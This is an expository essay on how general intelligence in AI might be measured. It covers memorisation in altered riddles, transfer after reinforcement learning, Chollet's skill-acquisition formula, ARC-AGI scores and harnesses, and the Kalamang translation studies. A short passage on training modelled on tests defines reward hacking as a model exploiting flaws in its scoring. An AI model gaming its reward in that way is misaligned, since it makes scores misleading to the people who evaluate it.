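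A bigger change to a familiar task makes the familiar answer wrong. In an earlier study of this kind, Tomer Ullman showed models pictures that resembled classic optical illusions but contained no illusion, such as two lines that actually differed in length. The models reported an illusion anyway.

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) did the same with words. In a well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. The answer is that Friday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so the answer is simply that three days have passed. The researchers made 30 such pairs. They gave each item ten times to nine language models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and gave 100 people six items each.

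| | Real riddles | Riddles with the trick removed |
|---|---|---|
| Nine language models | 84.9% correct | 50.7% correct |
| 100 people | 50.5% correct | 80.5% correct |

Fascendini and colleagues then checked for memorisation by giving each model the first 40% of a riddle and asking it to continue word for word. The models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost exactly. A model that recalled a riddle better was more likely to solve it (odds ratio 1.43) and less likely to solve its altered twin (0.76). This pattern is hard to explain unless the models were partly retrieving answers.

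The comparison with people is uneven because the researchers threw out answers from participants who already knew a riddle, which they could not do for the models. They also switched off the models' extended reasoning and asked for one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation. A model that was free to work through the problem might have noticed that nothing about Monday needs explaining. Results also varied between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped looking for a trick on most of the altered riddles, so the failure is not inherent to pretraining.

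*MemoReason* (2026) found a similar pattern with another altered task. It replaced the real people, places and figures in documents with fictitious ones and asked models questions that they had to answer from the document. All nine models did significantly worse when the replacement changed the correct answer. When the answer stayed the same, the effect ranged from a loss of 6.0 points to a gain of 1.5. This suggests that the models were drawing on remembered facts even though the document supplied different ones.

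*Load-Bearing Context* (2026) used 53 puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, in which the solver works out how an unfamiliar language functions from a few translated examples. When the examples were altered, three leading models still gave answers that nobody could have derived from the altered text. The models may have memorised the published solutions or fallen back on patterns from languages that are common in their training data. The study did not test versions of the models with extended thinking.

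Agüera y Arcas and Norvig anticipated this objection and replied that good tests already include questions that memory alone can't answer. The experiments partly support their reply, because a model that solves half of the altered riddles is doing more than reciting, since the recited answer would be wrong. But the gap between 84.9% and 50.7% suggests how much familiarity can inflate a score, and most scores are published without results from an altered version of the test for comparison.

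### Training modelled on the tests

Sutskever suspects that companies design reinforcement-learning environments with the evaluations in mind. He was trying to explain why current models do very well on hard tests, yet may respond to a bug report by introducing a second bug, then bring back the first when told about the second. Both observations make sense if developers train for the tests and the models generalise poorly. "Reward hacking" normally means a model exploiting a flaw in its scoring, but Patel joked that the real reward hacking is done by researchers who focus too much on the tests.

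Agüera y Arcas and Norvig conceded in 2023 that examiners can assume broad competence in a person who passes a law exam, but that developers often tune a model narrowly to the types of question on the exam.

This objection doesn't apply to what a model learned in pretraining. It does weaken the evidence that a model can handle unforeseen tasks, because a test can't show this if the developers foresaw the test. Patel described two solutions. Developers could keep adding environments until they cover everything that matters, or they could find a way to make learning in one environment improve performance in others. Adding environments would produce something like the store of skills. Several groups have measured how much improvement already carries over between environments.

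In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used 16 benchmarks to compare 18 open models before and after reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.87% in the subjects the models had trained on and fell by 3.19% in other subjects. The largest contrast was in a coding model that gained 30.12% on coding and lost 23.31% elsewhere. Because the 18 models differed in many ways, the researchers also trained three copies of one small model, each on 40,000 problems from a single area. Training on maths improved coding and vice versa, but neither improved law, finance or medicine. Training on these more knowledge-heavy subjects did improve maths and coding.

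The starting model matters as much as the subject it is trained on. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B on the same 48,000 maths problems. Both got better at maths, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse.

Cheng and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which a solver first picks a strategy and then carries it out. Training on maths changes how often the solver picks each strategy, and the change spreads to other problems in proportion to how similar they look to the network. For a strategy z and a new problem x′, the rule is

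new P(z | x′) ∝ old P(z | x′) × ∏ᵢ [new P(z | xᵢ) / old P(z | xᵢ)]^cᵢ

where the xᵢ are the training problems and cᵢ measures the overlap between x′ and xᵢ. Suppose there is one training problem and two strategies, which the solver at first picks equally often. Training moves the split on that problem from 50/50 to 90/10. If a new problem has an overlap of 1 and also began at 50/50, it moves to 90/10 as well. That is a benefit if the favoured strategy works there, but if only the other one works, the chance of picking a working strategy falls from 50% to 10%. The same mechanism can therefore produce both transfer and forgetting.

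Their measurements fit this account fairly well. Over 240 questions with 16 answers each, the average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 before training to 2.66 after. About 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that did not appear in the original model's 16 answers, although the original model may just use it rarely. In maths especially, the trained model usually solved more problems than the original at the first attempt, but fewer when both had 1,024 attempts at each problem.

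Other experiments found more transfer. *REASONING GYM* (2025) trained models only on games and found gains of 21.8% on algebra and 13.1% on a set of cognitive tasks, even though the models did not become good at the games. Logic training improved reasoning about graphs (networks of points and links) by 9.1%. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), training on maths raised a model's average on puzzles from 9.07 to 24.08 with one dataset and to 21.13 with another. It also made the model worse at coding, in contrast to what Hu and colleagues found.

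*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) links the uneven results to pretraining. Maths, coding and science improved when the reinforcement learning was in other subjects, while logic, simulation and questions about tables barely did. Maths, coding and science are more common in pretraining data, so reinforcement learning may be bringing out knowledge the model already has. Even in maths and coding, the hardest benchmarks improved much less. *When Domains Interact* (2026) found the same division in a smaller model, whose skill at logic and puzzles came mainly from training on them.

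That conflicts with the puzzle scores that more than doubled after maths training. But the two studies used different puzzles, which a network may not process as a single domain. All of these experiments also used open models that are small compared with the leading commercial ones, and most trained them on one subject at a time, which commercial developers do not do. The experiments show that skills can carry over to untrained tasks, but not reliably enough to assume that they will. If transfer depends on what pretraining covered, a language model's breadth comes largely from the breadth of its data.

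### Pretraining as an imitation of learning

In *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, a theoretical monograph without experiments, Kriuk (2026) objects to definitions of AGI based on what a system can learn. He thinks systems that "merely simulate learning through sufficiently broad pretraining" could satisfy them. He imagines a fixed system so large that it has absorbed every task in some range during training and does nothing special when it is given one of them. He writes that such a system "is not adaptive; it is pretrained".

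Kriuk would define narrowness by who does the adapting. If circumstances change and a person has to alter the system from outside, the system is narrow, however many tasks it can do. By this standard most language models are narrow, since people have to write new prompts, choose documents for the model to consult, or train it further. He proposes to measure the human contribution by counting hyperparameters, the settings that a person chooses:

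adaptivity = (1 − h / h_max) × ρ

Here h is the number of settings a system needs per task, h_max is the number a hand-tuned specialist system needs, and ρ is the system's performance as a fraction of the specialist's. A system that needs 5 settings where the specialist needs 50, and performs 90% as well, scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

Counting the human work is useful and fits the AlphaZero case well, but treating a prompt as an alteration from outside is less convincing. A new employee also needs someone to explain the job, and we don't consider her narrow for that reason. Explaining a task to a system is different from rebuilding the system to do it, though a long prompt full of worked examples falls somewhere between the two.

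A language model could also qualify under Kriuk's own definition, which requires a system to reconfigure itself according to what it infers about the task. He lists in-context learning as one acceptable way to do this. A model that reads the rules of a new card game and changes its play accordingly is doing more than his imagined fixed system. To distinguish it from a model that only appears to adapt, an examiner needs a game that pretraining did not cover, and must therefore know when one task differs from another.

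### How many tasks there are

*Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015) tries to establish a common basis for testing people, animals and machines. It observes that cognitive tests consist of tasks, so evaluators need a clear view of what a task is and how to compare tasks. There is no generally accepted view of either.

*Extended Intelligence* (2022) points out that any collection of tasks also defines a single task, which is to get the best overall score on the collection. A system with the same abilities can thus be called narrow or general depending on how its tasks are counted. Language models can be called narrow if everything they do is described as one task, predicting text. The chess network can be called general if each chess position counts as a separate task, which gives around 10⁴⁷ tasks by one estimate.

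Consider chess, chess with a changed rule, and a board game that nobody outside the examiner's office has seen. A well-known variant called Chess960 shuffles the pieces on the back row before the game, which gives 960 possible starting positions, one of them the ordinary one. Suppose that a system plays well from all 960 but can't play the unknown game at all. Its score for generality depends on who is counting:

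| What counts as one task | Tasks | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Each starting position, plus the unknown game | 961 | 960 (99.9%) |
| Each set of rules | 3 | 2 (67%) |
| Playing any board game from its rules | 1 | 0 (0%) |

Whether a task differs enough from earlier ones to count as new depends on the learner. Mészáros and colleagues tested their chess network on Chess960 and on Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all the pawns. The network had trained only on ordinary chess and received no signal that the rules had changed.

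| | Ordinary chess | Chess960 | Horde |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal moves | 99.92% | 99.36% | 95.96% |
| Place among six programs | 3rd | 5th | 6th |
| Lichess rating | 1550 | 1571 | 1178 |
| Share of Lichess players it outranked | 48.5% | 42.9% | 8.4% |

On Lichess, Chess960 looks like almost the same task as chess. It looks harder against weakened versions of Stockfish, where the network dropped two places. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that the results differ because human players rely on memorised openings and so also lose some strength in Chess960, while Stockfish searches for the best move in the same way from any starting position.

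Horde was plainly a different task for the network in strategy, though the legal moves were nearly the same. The network won 76 of 250 tournament games as Black, with the usual pieces and an unfamiliar goal, but only 31 of 250 as White, with an unfamiliar army and the usual goal. Someone comparing the rules would probably consider the new goal the bigger change. A human chess player would need only a sentence of explanation to start playing Horde, but standard Stockfish, which aims at checkmate, could not play it because White has no king. The researchers had to replace Stockfish with a version built for variants.

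It is easier to tell what each system would need to play the unknown game than whether the game is new to it. The chess network could not represent the board, so its builders would have to make another network. AlphaZero's engineers would have to program the rules and run the training again. A language model could start from the printed rules, without further work by its developers. But even an examiner who had just invented the game could not be sure how new it was to the model, because the rules might closely resemble those of a published game that was in the model's pretraining data but unknown to the examiner.

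## Measuring how efficiently a system learns new tasks

To judge how well a system learns a game, an examiner needs to know how well it could already play. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) accounts for this prior knowledge by defining intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much skill a system gains at new tasks relative to what it already knows and how much practice it gets.

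A large vocabulary suggests a good learner in people but not in machines, and Chollet makes the same point about skill at chess. He says developers can give a system any level of skill at a task, using hand-written knowledge or enormous amounts of training data, without making it better at handling anything new. The program's skill may reflect the intelligence of the researchers who made it. Chollet offers his definition as a guide for research and does not claim that it is the only valid one.

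### The learner and the programs it produces

Chollet distinguishes the learner, which he calls an "intelligent system", from the "skill program" it produces for a particular task. In AlphaZero's case, the training algorithm is the learner and the finished chess network is a skill program.

In this scheme, learning a card game would go as follows:

1. The task generates a situation, such as a hand of cards.
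2. The learner, without seeing that hand, produces a skill program from what it knows so far.
3. The skill program picks a card.
4. The task scores the choice and sends back feedback, which may be partial or late.
5. The learner updates itself, and the cycle starts again.

When training ends, the learner produces a final skill program, and only that program takes part in the evaluation. It can store information in working memory, but the learner can no longer improve the program. Skill is the program's average score over all possible evaluations, so it is a property of the frozen program, while intelligence is a property of the learner.

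The learner does not adapt during evaluation, unlike a pupil, who keeps adapting while she works through a school exam. Chollet would therefore model an exam as further training with blank feedback. For simplicity, he also assumes that the learner starts each task with only its built-in knowledge, though he says the scheme could cover learners that carry skills from one task to another.

### Difficulty, priors and experience

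Chollet measures knowledge by the length of computer programs. The algorithmic complexity of a string of bits s, written H(s), is the length of the shortest program that outputs s. H(s | r) is the length of the shortest program that outputs s when given r as input. H(s | r) is small if r contains most of s, and about as large as H(s) if r has nothing to do with s.

Let Sol be the shortest skill program that reaches a chosen level of skill in the evaluation. Let Train be the shortest program that would have done as well as possible in the training situations. The generalization difficulty of the task is

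difficulty = H(Sol | Train) / H(Sol)

Chollet describes difficulty in words as the fraction of the solution that the training program explains, but his formula gives the fraction left unexplained. The formula is the one to follow, because it fits his comment that difficulty is zero when the training program already works in the evaluation. If the solution is 1,000 bits long and it takes at least 400 bits to turn the training program into the solution, the difficulty is 0.4.

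He illustrates the idea with labelled points on a line. The training points are −0.75, labelled false, and 0.15, labelled true. The rule "true if x is above zero" is very short and fits both, but it fails on a later point, −0.1, which is true. A program that stored the training points and copied the label of the nearest one would get it right, though it would be longer. The shortest program that fits the training data may therefore leave out information needed for later cases.

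This measure ignores what the learner had at the start. Suppose the developers of a card-playing system built in a library of tactics for similar games. Information missing from the training hands might be in the library. Chollet therefore defines a "developer-aware" difficulty, which also takes the initial system, IS₀, as given:

GD = H(Sol | Train, IS₀) / H(Sol)

If the library cuts the missing 400 bits to 100, GD is 0.1. For a pretrained language model, the initial system includes everything that pretraining and post-training left in its weights, including anything the developers didn't know about.

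Priors, meaning what the learner already knows about the task, have a similar formula:

P = [H(Sol) − H(Sol | IS₀)] / H(Sol)

P is 0 if the initial system is no help with the task and 1 if it already contains the solution. Only relevant knowledge counts towards P, so a language model learning a card game could get a much higher P from knowing a similar game, but almost no increase from what it knows about cooking.

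Experience is the relevant, new information that arrives during training. At each step t, Chollet compares how much of the solution the learner lacks before and after it gets the latest data:

E = Σₜ [H(Sol | ISₜ) − H(Sol | ISₜ, dataₜ)] / H(Sol)

If a fast learner learns everything useful from the first ten hands, only those ten count as its experience, even if it plays ninety more, whereas a slow learner that needs all hundred hands has a hundred counted.

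Chollet puts these quantities together as follows:

intelligence = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ_C p(C) × GD / (P + E)]

Here θ is the required skill at a task and ω is the value the evaluator places on reaching it. C is a curriculum, meaning one possible sequence of situations, responses and feedback, and p(C) is its probability. The sum includes only curricula after which the learner reaches the required skill, so a learner that often fails gets a lower score. The formula divides the difficulty of a task by the information the learner had about it, takes the expected value, weights it by skill and importance, and averages over the tasks in the chosen scope. A second version uses the best skill the learner can reach at each task instead of a fixed standard.

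### Two systems with equal skill

Suppose two systems learn a new card game and become equally good at it. To simplify the arithmetic, let ω × θ be 1 and assume each system is certain to follow one particular curriculum.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Priors (P) | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Experience (E) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Developer-aware difficulty (GD) | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| GD / (P + E) | 0.6 / 0.3 = 2 | 0.1 / 0.9 ≈ 0.11 |

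A and B would draw in a tournament, but A's score is 18 times B's. Built-in knowledge lowers B's score in two ways, because it raises B's priors and leaves less of the solution for B to find. If the difficulty had been 0.6 for both, B would have scored about 0.67, and A's score would have been only three times as high.

A can succeed even though its priors and experience cover only 0.3 of the solution, because Chollet measures them against the shortest program that performs well enough, and a learner can succeed with a different, longer one.

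The store of skills described earlier would score close to zero on any job it was built for, and the quick learner would score much higher.

No one can calculate these scores for a real system. Finding H(s) requires ruling out every shorter program, including those that run for a very long time and might eventually output s. No general method can tell which programs will ever stop, so none can compute H. File compression gives an upper limit on H(s), but the true value could be far lower. The formula also requires the probability of every curriculum and a value for every task. Researchers therefore need a test that controls for priors and measures experience more simply.

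### The grid puzzles

Chollet proposed a test that would assume only the knowledge that people seem to be born with. He based his list of that knowledge on Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology. It covers objects, agents with goals, small numbers and basic geometry. The test could not use language or even arrows, because people have to learn what those mean. Chollet added that a system that starts with more knowledge should not take the test, since comparing it with people would be unfair. Language models do start with more, so their scores are informative only to the extent that the extra knowledge doesn't help.

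The resulting test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles on coloured grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. Each puzzle shows a handful of input grids with their outputs, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new input. In an easy puzzle, the rule might be to fill in any hole in a shape. The examples are the only experience the solver gets, and each puzzle has its own rule.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a technical report from the ARC Prize Foundation, describes how the scores rose. Chollet co-founded the foundation, which runs the tests and offers prizes for solving them. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, scored about 20% by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024, test-time training, which adjusts a network's weights on the examples in the puzzle it is solving, reached 53.5%. Language models that answered immediately did badly even after years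 of growth, but models that first generated a long chain of reasoning did much better, beginning with OpenAI's o1 and o3.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids of ARC-AGI-1 but used rules with several steps. People take about 300 seconds per puzzle, compared with 30 on the original test. The best entry in that year's competition scored 24%. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Both tests had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between the strongest models.

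### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move, or select a cell. Nothing moves between turns, so reflexes don't help. The instructions to a model begin "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", but don't define winning. The player has to try actions, work out their effects, guess the goal and plan how to reach it.

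Each game has several levels. The first is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later ones combine what the player has learned. To rule out luck, the designers ran a program that tried as many as a million random moves, and it had to fail every level after the tutorial.

They also needed a way to tell whether a game was new, so they tested whether one program could solve two games while being no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined. If so, the games were probably too similar. This is a workable version of Chollet's idea that knowing one solution may shorten the description of another, although it uses programs that somebody has written rather than the shortest possible ones. The test compares the games with each other and cannot show how much a particular model already knows about them.

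Of the 135 games, 25 are public and serve only as a demonstration. The foundation uses another 55, called "semi-private", to test commercial models over the internet, which carries a small risk of leaks. The remaining 55 are for the competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two finished every level. The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that some people solved each one the first time they encountered it, not that a typical person would solve them all.

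The score compares the number of actions a model takes with a human baseline. The designers rank the people who finished a level by how few actions they used and take someone near the middle, such as the third of five. If that person needed h actions and the model needed a, the model's score for the level is

S = [min(1.15, h / a)]²

The cap of 1.15 stops one lucky shortcut from dominating the result. Squaring increases the penalty for extra actions, so a model that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%.

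Later levels carry more weight. In a five-level game, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which add up to 15. Suppose a model matches the baseline on levels one and three, takes twice as many actions as the baseline on level two, and never finishes level four. Its score for the game is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 1) / 15, or 30%. Another cap limits the game score to the weighted share of levels completed, in this case 6/15, or 40%. To save money, the foundation stops a model that has used five times the human median number of actions on a level.

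Counting actions measures experience, whereas the grid puzzles only kept it small. The measure is rough because Chollet's formula counts the relevant information a learner receives, and an action may reveal a great deal or nothing. The score also leaves out priors and generalization difficulty, so systems A and B would get the same result if they used the same number of actions.

### The scores in 2026

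At launch, every leading model scored below 1%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported a best score of 0.37%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Scores were then measured against the second-best of ten human players. In the designers' report as revised in April, with the baseline described above, Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported lower scores for the next models, 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7.

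Scores rose quickly from July. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave one result for Astra with each of two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that feeds it observations, carries out its actions and manages its memory. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, an article for a small technology news site, reported the newest figures, which the foundation announced on 4 December.

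| Reported in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March, revised in April | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

A score below 100% can still be better than an ordinary person's. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimated from game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. This figure is only a rough guide, because OpenAI has an interest in how its models compare with people and the semi-private games are harder.

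Running in the adapter at its highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Leading models tended either to miss how a game worked or to use about as many actions as a person once they understood it. ARC Prize had expected machines to keep needing many more actions than people even after they could finish the games. On this measure, a pretrained model can learn an unfamiliar game from as little interaction as people need, though the measure doesn't show how much of that efficiency came from prior knowledge.

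### What the harnesses keep

A model's weights stay fixed while it plays a game, so anything it learns about the game is available only while the harness keeps it in the context window.

The standard harness is the same for every company's models. It keeps the model's visible replies, in which the model can leave itself notes, but discards the private reasoning behind them. The adapter uses features that the company designed for its own model. For Astra, it keeps the private reasoning from one move to the next and, when the record gets too long, replaces older parts with a summary, a step called compaction.

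OpenAI had complained in July about the version of the standard harness then in use, which discarded the model's reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. As a result, GPT-5.6 Sol kept having to figure out the same game. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output.

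Astra's results at different settings for reasoning effort show how much the harness matters:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider's adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
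| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Astra scored 34 points higher with reasoning set to "none" in the adapter than with maximum reasoning in the standard harness. It also criticised the widespread comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because the scores came from different harnesses.

In the standard harness, a little reasoning led to worse results than no reasoning. This may be because a model with its private reasoning switched off does more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps.

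These results make it hard to say which score belongs to "the model". In March the foundation said that its official results would use no harness, reasoning that a future AGI would not need people to build it special equipment for each new task. But the software that passed moves back and forth still determined what the model could remember. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported a common criticism that the 99.9% relied on proprietary software rival developers could not use. That is a fair reason not to rank one company's adapter score against another's standard score, but a weaker reason to dismiss the adapter result, since Google's Argon later showed a similar gap with its own adapter.

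Chollet set a different rule when he responded to OpenAI's July results. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses that were built for the benchmark or contained knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings available to every customer, provided the tester reported them along with the cost. This fits his definition, because keeping a record of its own thoughts gives a system no advance knowledge of the game, and people taking the test also remember what they were thinking a moment ago.

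By that criterion, the adapter score is the better estimate of what Astra can learn in ordinary use. The standard score measures the model's narrower ability to decide what to write down for itself. ARC Prize now reports both, and still thinks a future AGI should be able to manage in the standard harness.

A harness called PRO-LONG went further by letting Astra write and run its own code, which it used to build tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added others for combat and for predicting the guards' patrols. The human testers had no such help, so ARC Prize attributes these results to the model and its tools together.

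### Preparation for the format

Even if every game is new, a developer can prepare a model for games of this type. The foundation believes that something similar happened with the grid puzzles, whether or not anyone intended it. A developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, and can repeat this for millions of puzzles until almost any test puzzle resembles one from training. The training data for Google's Gemini 3 evidently included the puzzle format, because when the foundation tested the model, its reasoning used the correct names for the colours in the puzzles, although the prompt gave only numbers and never mentioned ARC-AGI.

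Small systems built for the competitions show how much preparation can raise scores. Faisal reports that a network with only 76 million weights, which no one would call an AGI, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2 after being trained from scratch. Four teams passed 85% on the private puzzles, and the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25%. Her team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, gives the same figure.

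Something similar happened in the competition for ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize gave Tufa Labs a mid-year prize for a small open model that turns each game's screen into variables and writes code to test ideas about the game. The same team won the final competition with a score of 72.56%. The private games were new to its system, but the team had known for months what kind of game to expect.

Preparation raises scores even more on the public games. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, use a harness that makes a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against earlier observations, and plan with it. They changed no weights and report about 99% with Claude models and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol, which scores 13.3% in the official harness. The foundation has not verified these scores, and the researchers reran games with low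 scores and kept the better attempt. The foundation does not accept public scores as evidence of progress, and it released a program that gets 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

The main defence against preparation is that the private games differ from the public ones. The foundation had researchers build harnesses around three public games and then tried them on the rest. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 improved from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but stayed at 0% on another game. Strategies tailored to particular games may therefore be useless on games that work differently.

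That defence works less well against broad training on many kinds of puzzle games. The Decoder noted that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public and has not explained the jump in the model's score. The publication suggested targeted training as a possible cause, without evidence that Anthropic had used the actual games. ARC Prize attributed the improvement to better logical reasoning.

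Some evidence comes from Witness, Guanghan Ning's private set of interactive puzzle games. Opus 5's gain over Opus 4.8 was much smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3, and its Witness score of 43.4 was statistically tied with the scores of Kimi K3 and Fable 5. In a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 output the hidden rules before making a move. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with Opus 5 having been trained on data from this genre of games, though his test cannot show what data Anthropic used.

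In Chollet's formula, such training would raise P and probably lower GD, so the same performance would give a lower intelligence score. The ARC score does not adjust for this. A person who has played many video games also has a head start, so a test can be fair even if the system has had some preparation, but nobody has measured how the two head starts compare.

### Computing power

Only moves that affect the game count as actions, so a model can consider thousands of possible moves before making one and get the same score as if it had chosen immediately. *ARC-AGI-3* says that action efficiency takes account of several resources, including time and computing power. It does so only where taking fewer actions also reduces computing. A model that replaces trial and error on the screen with a compute-heavy internal search gets full credit.

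Astra cost far more per game than the human testers did. Its run in the adapter at high effort cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game, and its best run in the standard harness cost about $475 a game. The human testers received roughly $12.78 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. Most of that paid for their time. ARC Prize estimates that the electricity to power a brain for a 90-minute session would cost 0.6 cents.

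Chollet deliberately left computing out of his formula. He discussed adding the computing needed to learn or to act, as well as time, energy and risk, but thought it was most useful for researchers to work on using information efficiently. Keeping the quantities separate makes sense because a system that learns from few examples but needs a lot of computing may become cheaper to run with better hardware, while one that needs a million examples will remain useless for tasks that have only ten. Interactions can also be scarce, as when each trial of a medical treatment involves a patient.

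ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots the cost per task beside the score. Astra's best run in the standard harness was also its cheapest there, so better results did not simply come from spending more on reasoning. The adapter was cheaper than the standard harness at every setting. On 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved in both harnesses, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens and was about 3.66 times as fast, because much of the computing in the standard harness had gone into working things out again.

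### One class of puzzle

Chollet's formula takes an average over a scope of tasks, so a score on small grid games supports conclusions only about such games. The foundation defines AGI as a system's ability to acquire any skill that a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Learning a language or a trade, or forming a friendship, involves vague or contradictory information and goals that can change. By contrast, every ARC-AGI-3 game has fixed rules and a definite way to win, and most people who finish it do so within twenty minutes. ARC Prize acknowledged these limits at launch, saying that a perfect score would not prove that a system was an AGI, and it did not call Astra one.

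The designers chose such a narrow, artificial setting partly to keep other knowledge from affecting the results. A test of learning to do accounts would be more realistic, but a system could already have learned much of the task from textbooks in its training data.

The designers also argue that the earlier ARC-AGI-1 puzzles predicted something useful, because they detected the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024, and those models later made coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex commercially successful. This is a single example from people with a stake in the test. OpenAI offered a counterexample, saying that GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game when it was scoring 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. The low score evidently did not mean that the model was weak elsewhere, although the harness accounted for some of the discrepancy.

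According to Faisal, the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. It will focus on tasks that require a new idea rather than a combination of known ones.

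## What it means to give a human and a machine the same information

A learning definition of AGI requires a system to learn whatever a human can learn from the information the human would get. Nobody can apply it to a real system without saying which human, how much information and how long the learning may take. With those choices left open, the definition is a sentence with five blanks:

A definition of artificial general intelligence as a system that can learn any task a human can learn needs to specify which human the system is compared with, what information it learns from, how much time and how many attempts it gets, and what prior knowledge it starts with.

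Researchers specify some of the missing details when they need a milestone definite enough to forecast. One milestone in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of researchers' predictions, is to play a randomly selected computer game about as well as a human novice after less than 10 minutes of play. Another is to outperform novices on half of the Atari games after 20 minutes of play, with no game-specific knowledge. A harder one is to beat professional testers on all the Atari games. All three involve learning video games, but a system could reach one years before another.

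A machine can also meet a definition that limits learning time but fail one that limits attempts. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, faster than any person has mastered chess, but in that time it played far more games against itself than anyone could play in a lifetime.

"The same information" is ambiguous too. In the ARC grid puzzles, a person sees coloured squares while a language model receives rows of numbers. The content is identical, but the squares are better suited to human eyes and the numbers to a text model.

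Prior knowledge is the hardest part of the comparison to specify. Chollet's formula includes a term for it, but nobody can calculate its value for a person or a large model. Experimenters have instead given people and machines the same materials, measured how much each practiced, or prevented people from using knowledge they normally rely on.

### One grammar book for a person and a model

About 130 people in eastern Indonesia speak Kalamang, and the web contains almost no text in it. In 2023 Garrett Tanzer and colleagues gave several language models and a person who did not speak Kalamang the same reference materials, and had them translate sentences between Kalamang and English. *Cartridges* (2025) lists the materials as a grammar book, a word list and 375 sentences paired with translations.

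*Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (Petty, Goe and Linzen, 2026) reports that the models did better than chance but worse than the person, and that a later study by Google's Gemini team found the same for the models it tested. At first sight, the person was the better learner.

In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) investigated which part of the book the models were using. They separated the book's example sentences and word pairs from its explanations of the grammar, then gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash. They scored the translations with chrF++, which measures how much the characters and words overlap with those of a reference translation, on a scale from 0 to 100.

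| Material in the prompt | Length in tokens | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| The whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Its examples and word pairs | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Its explanations | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
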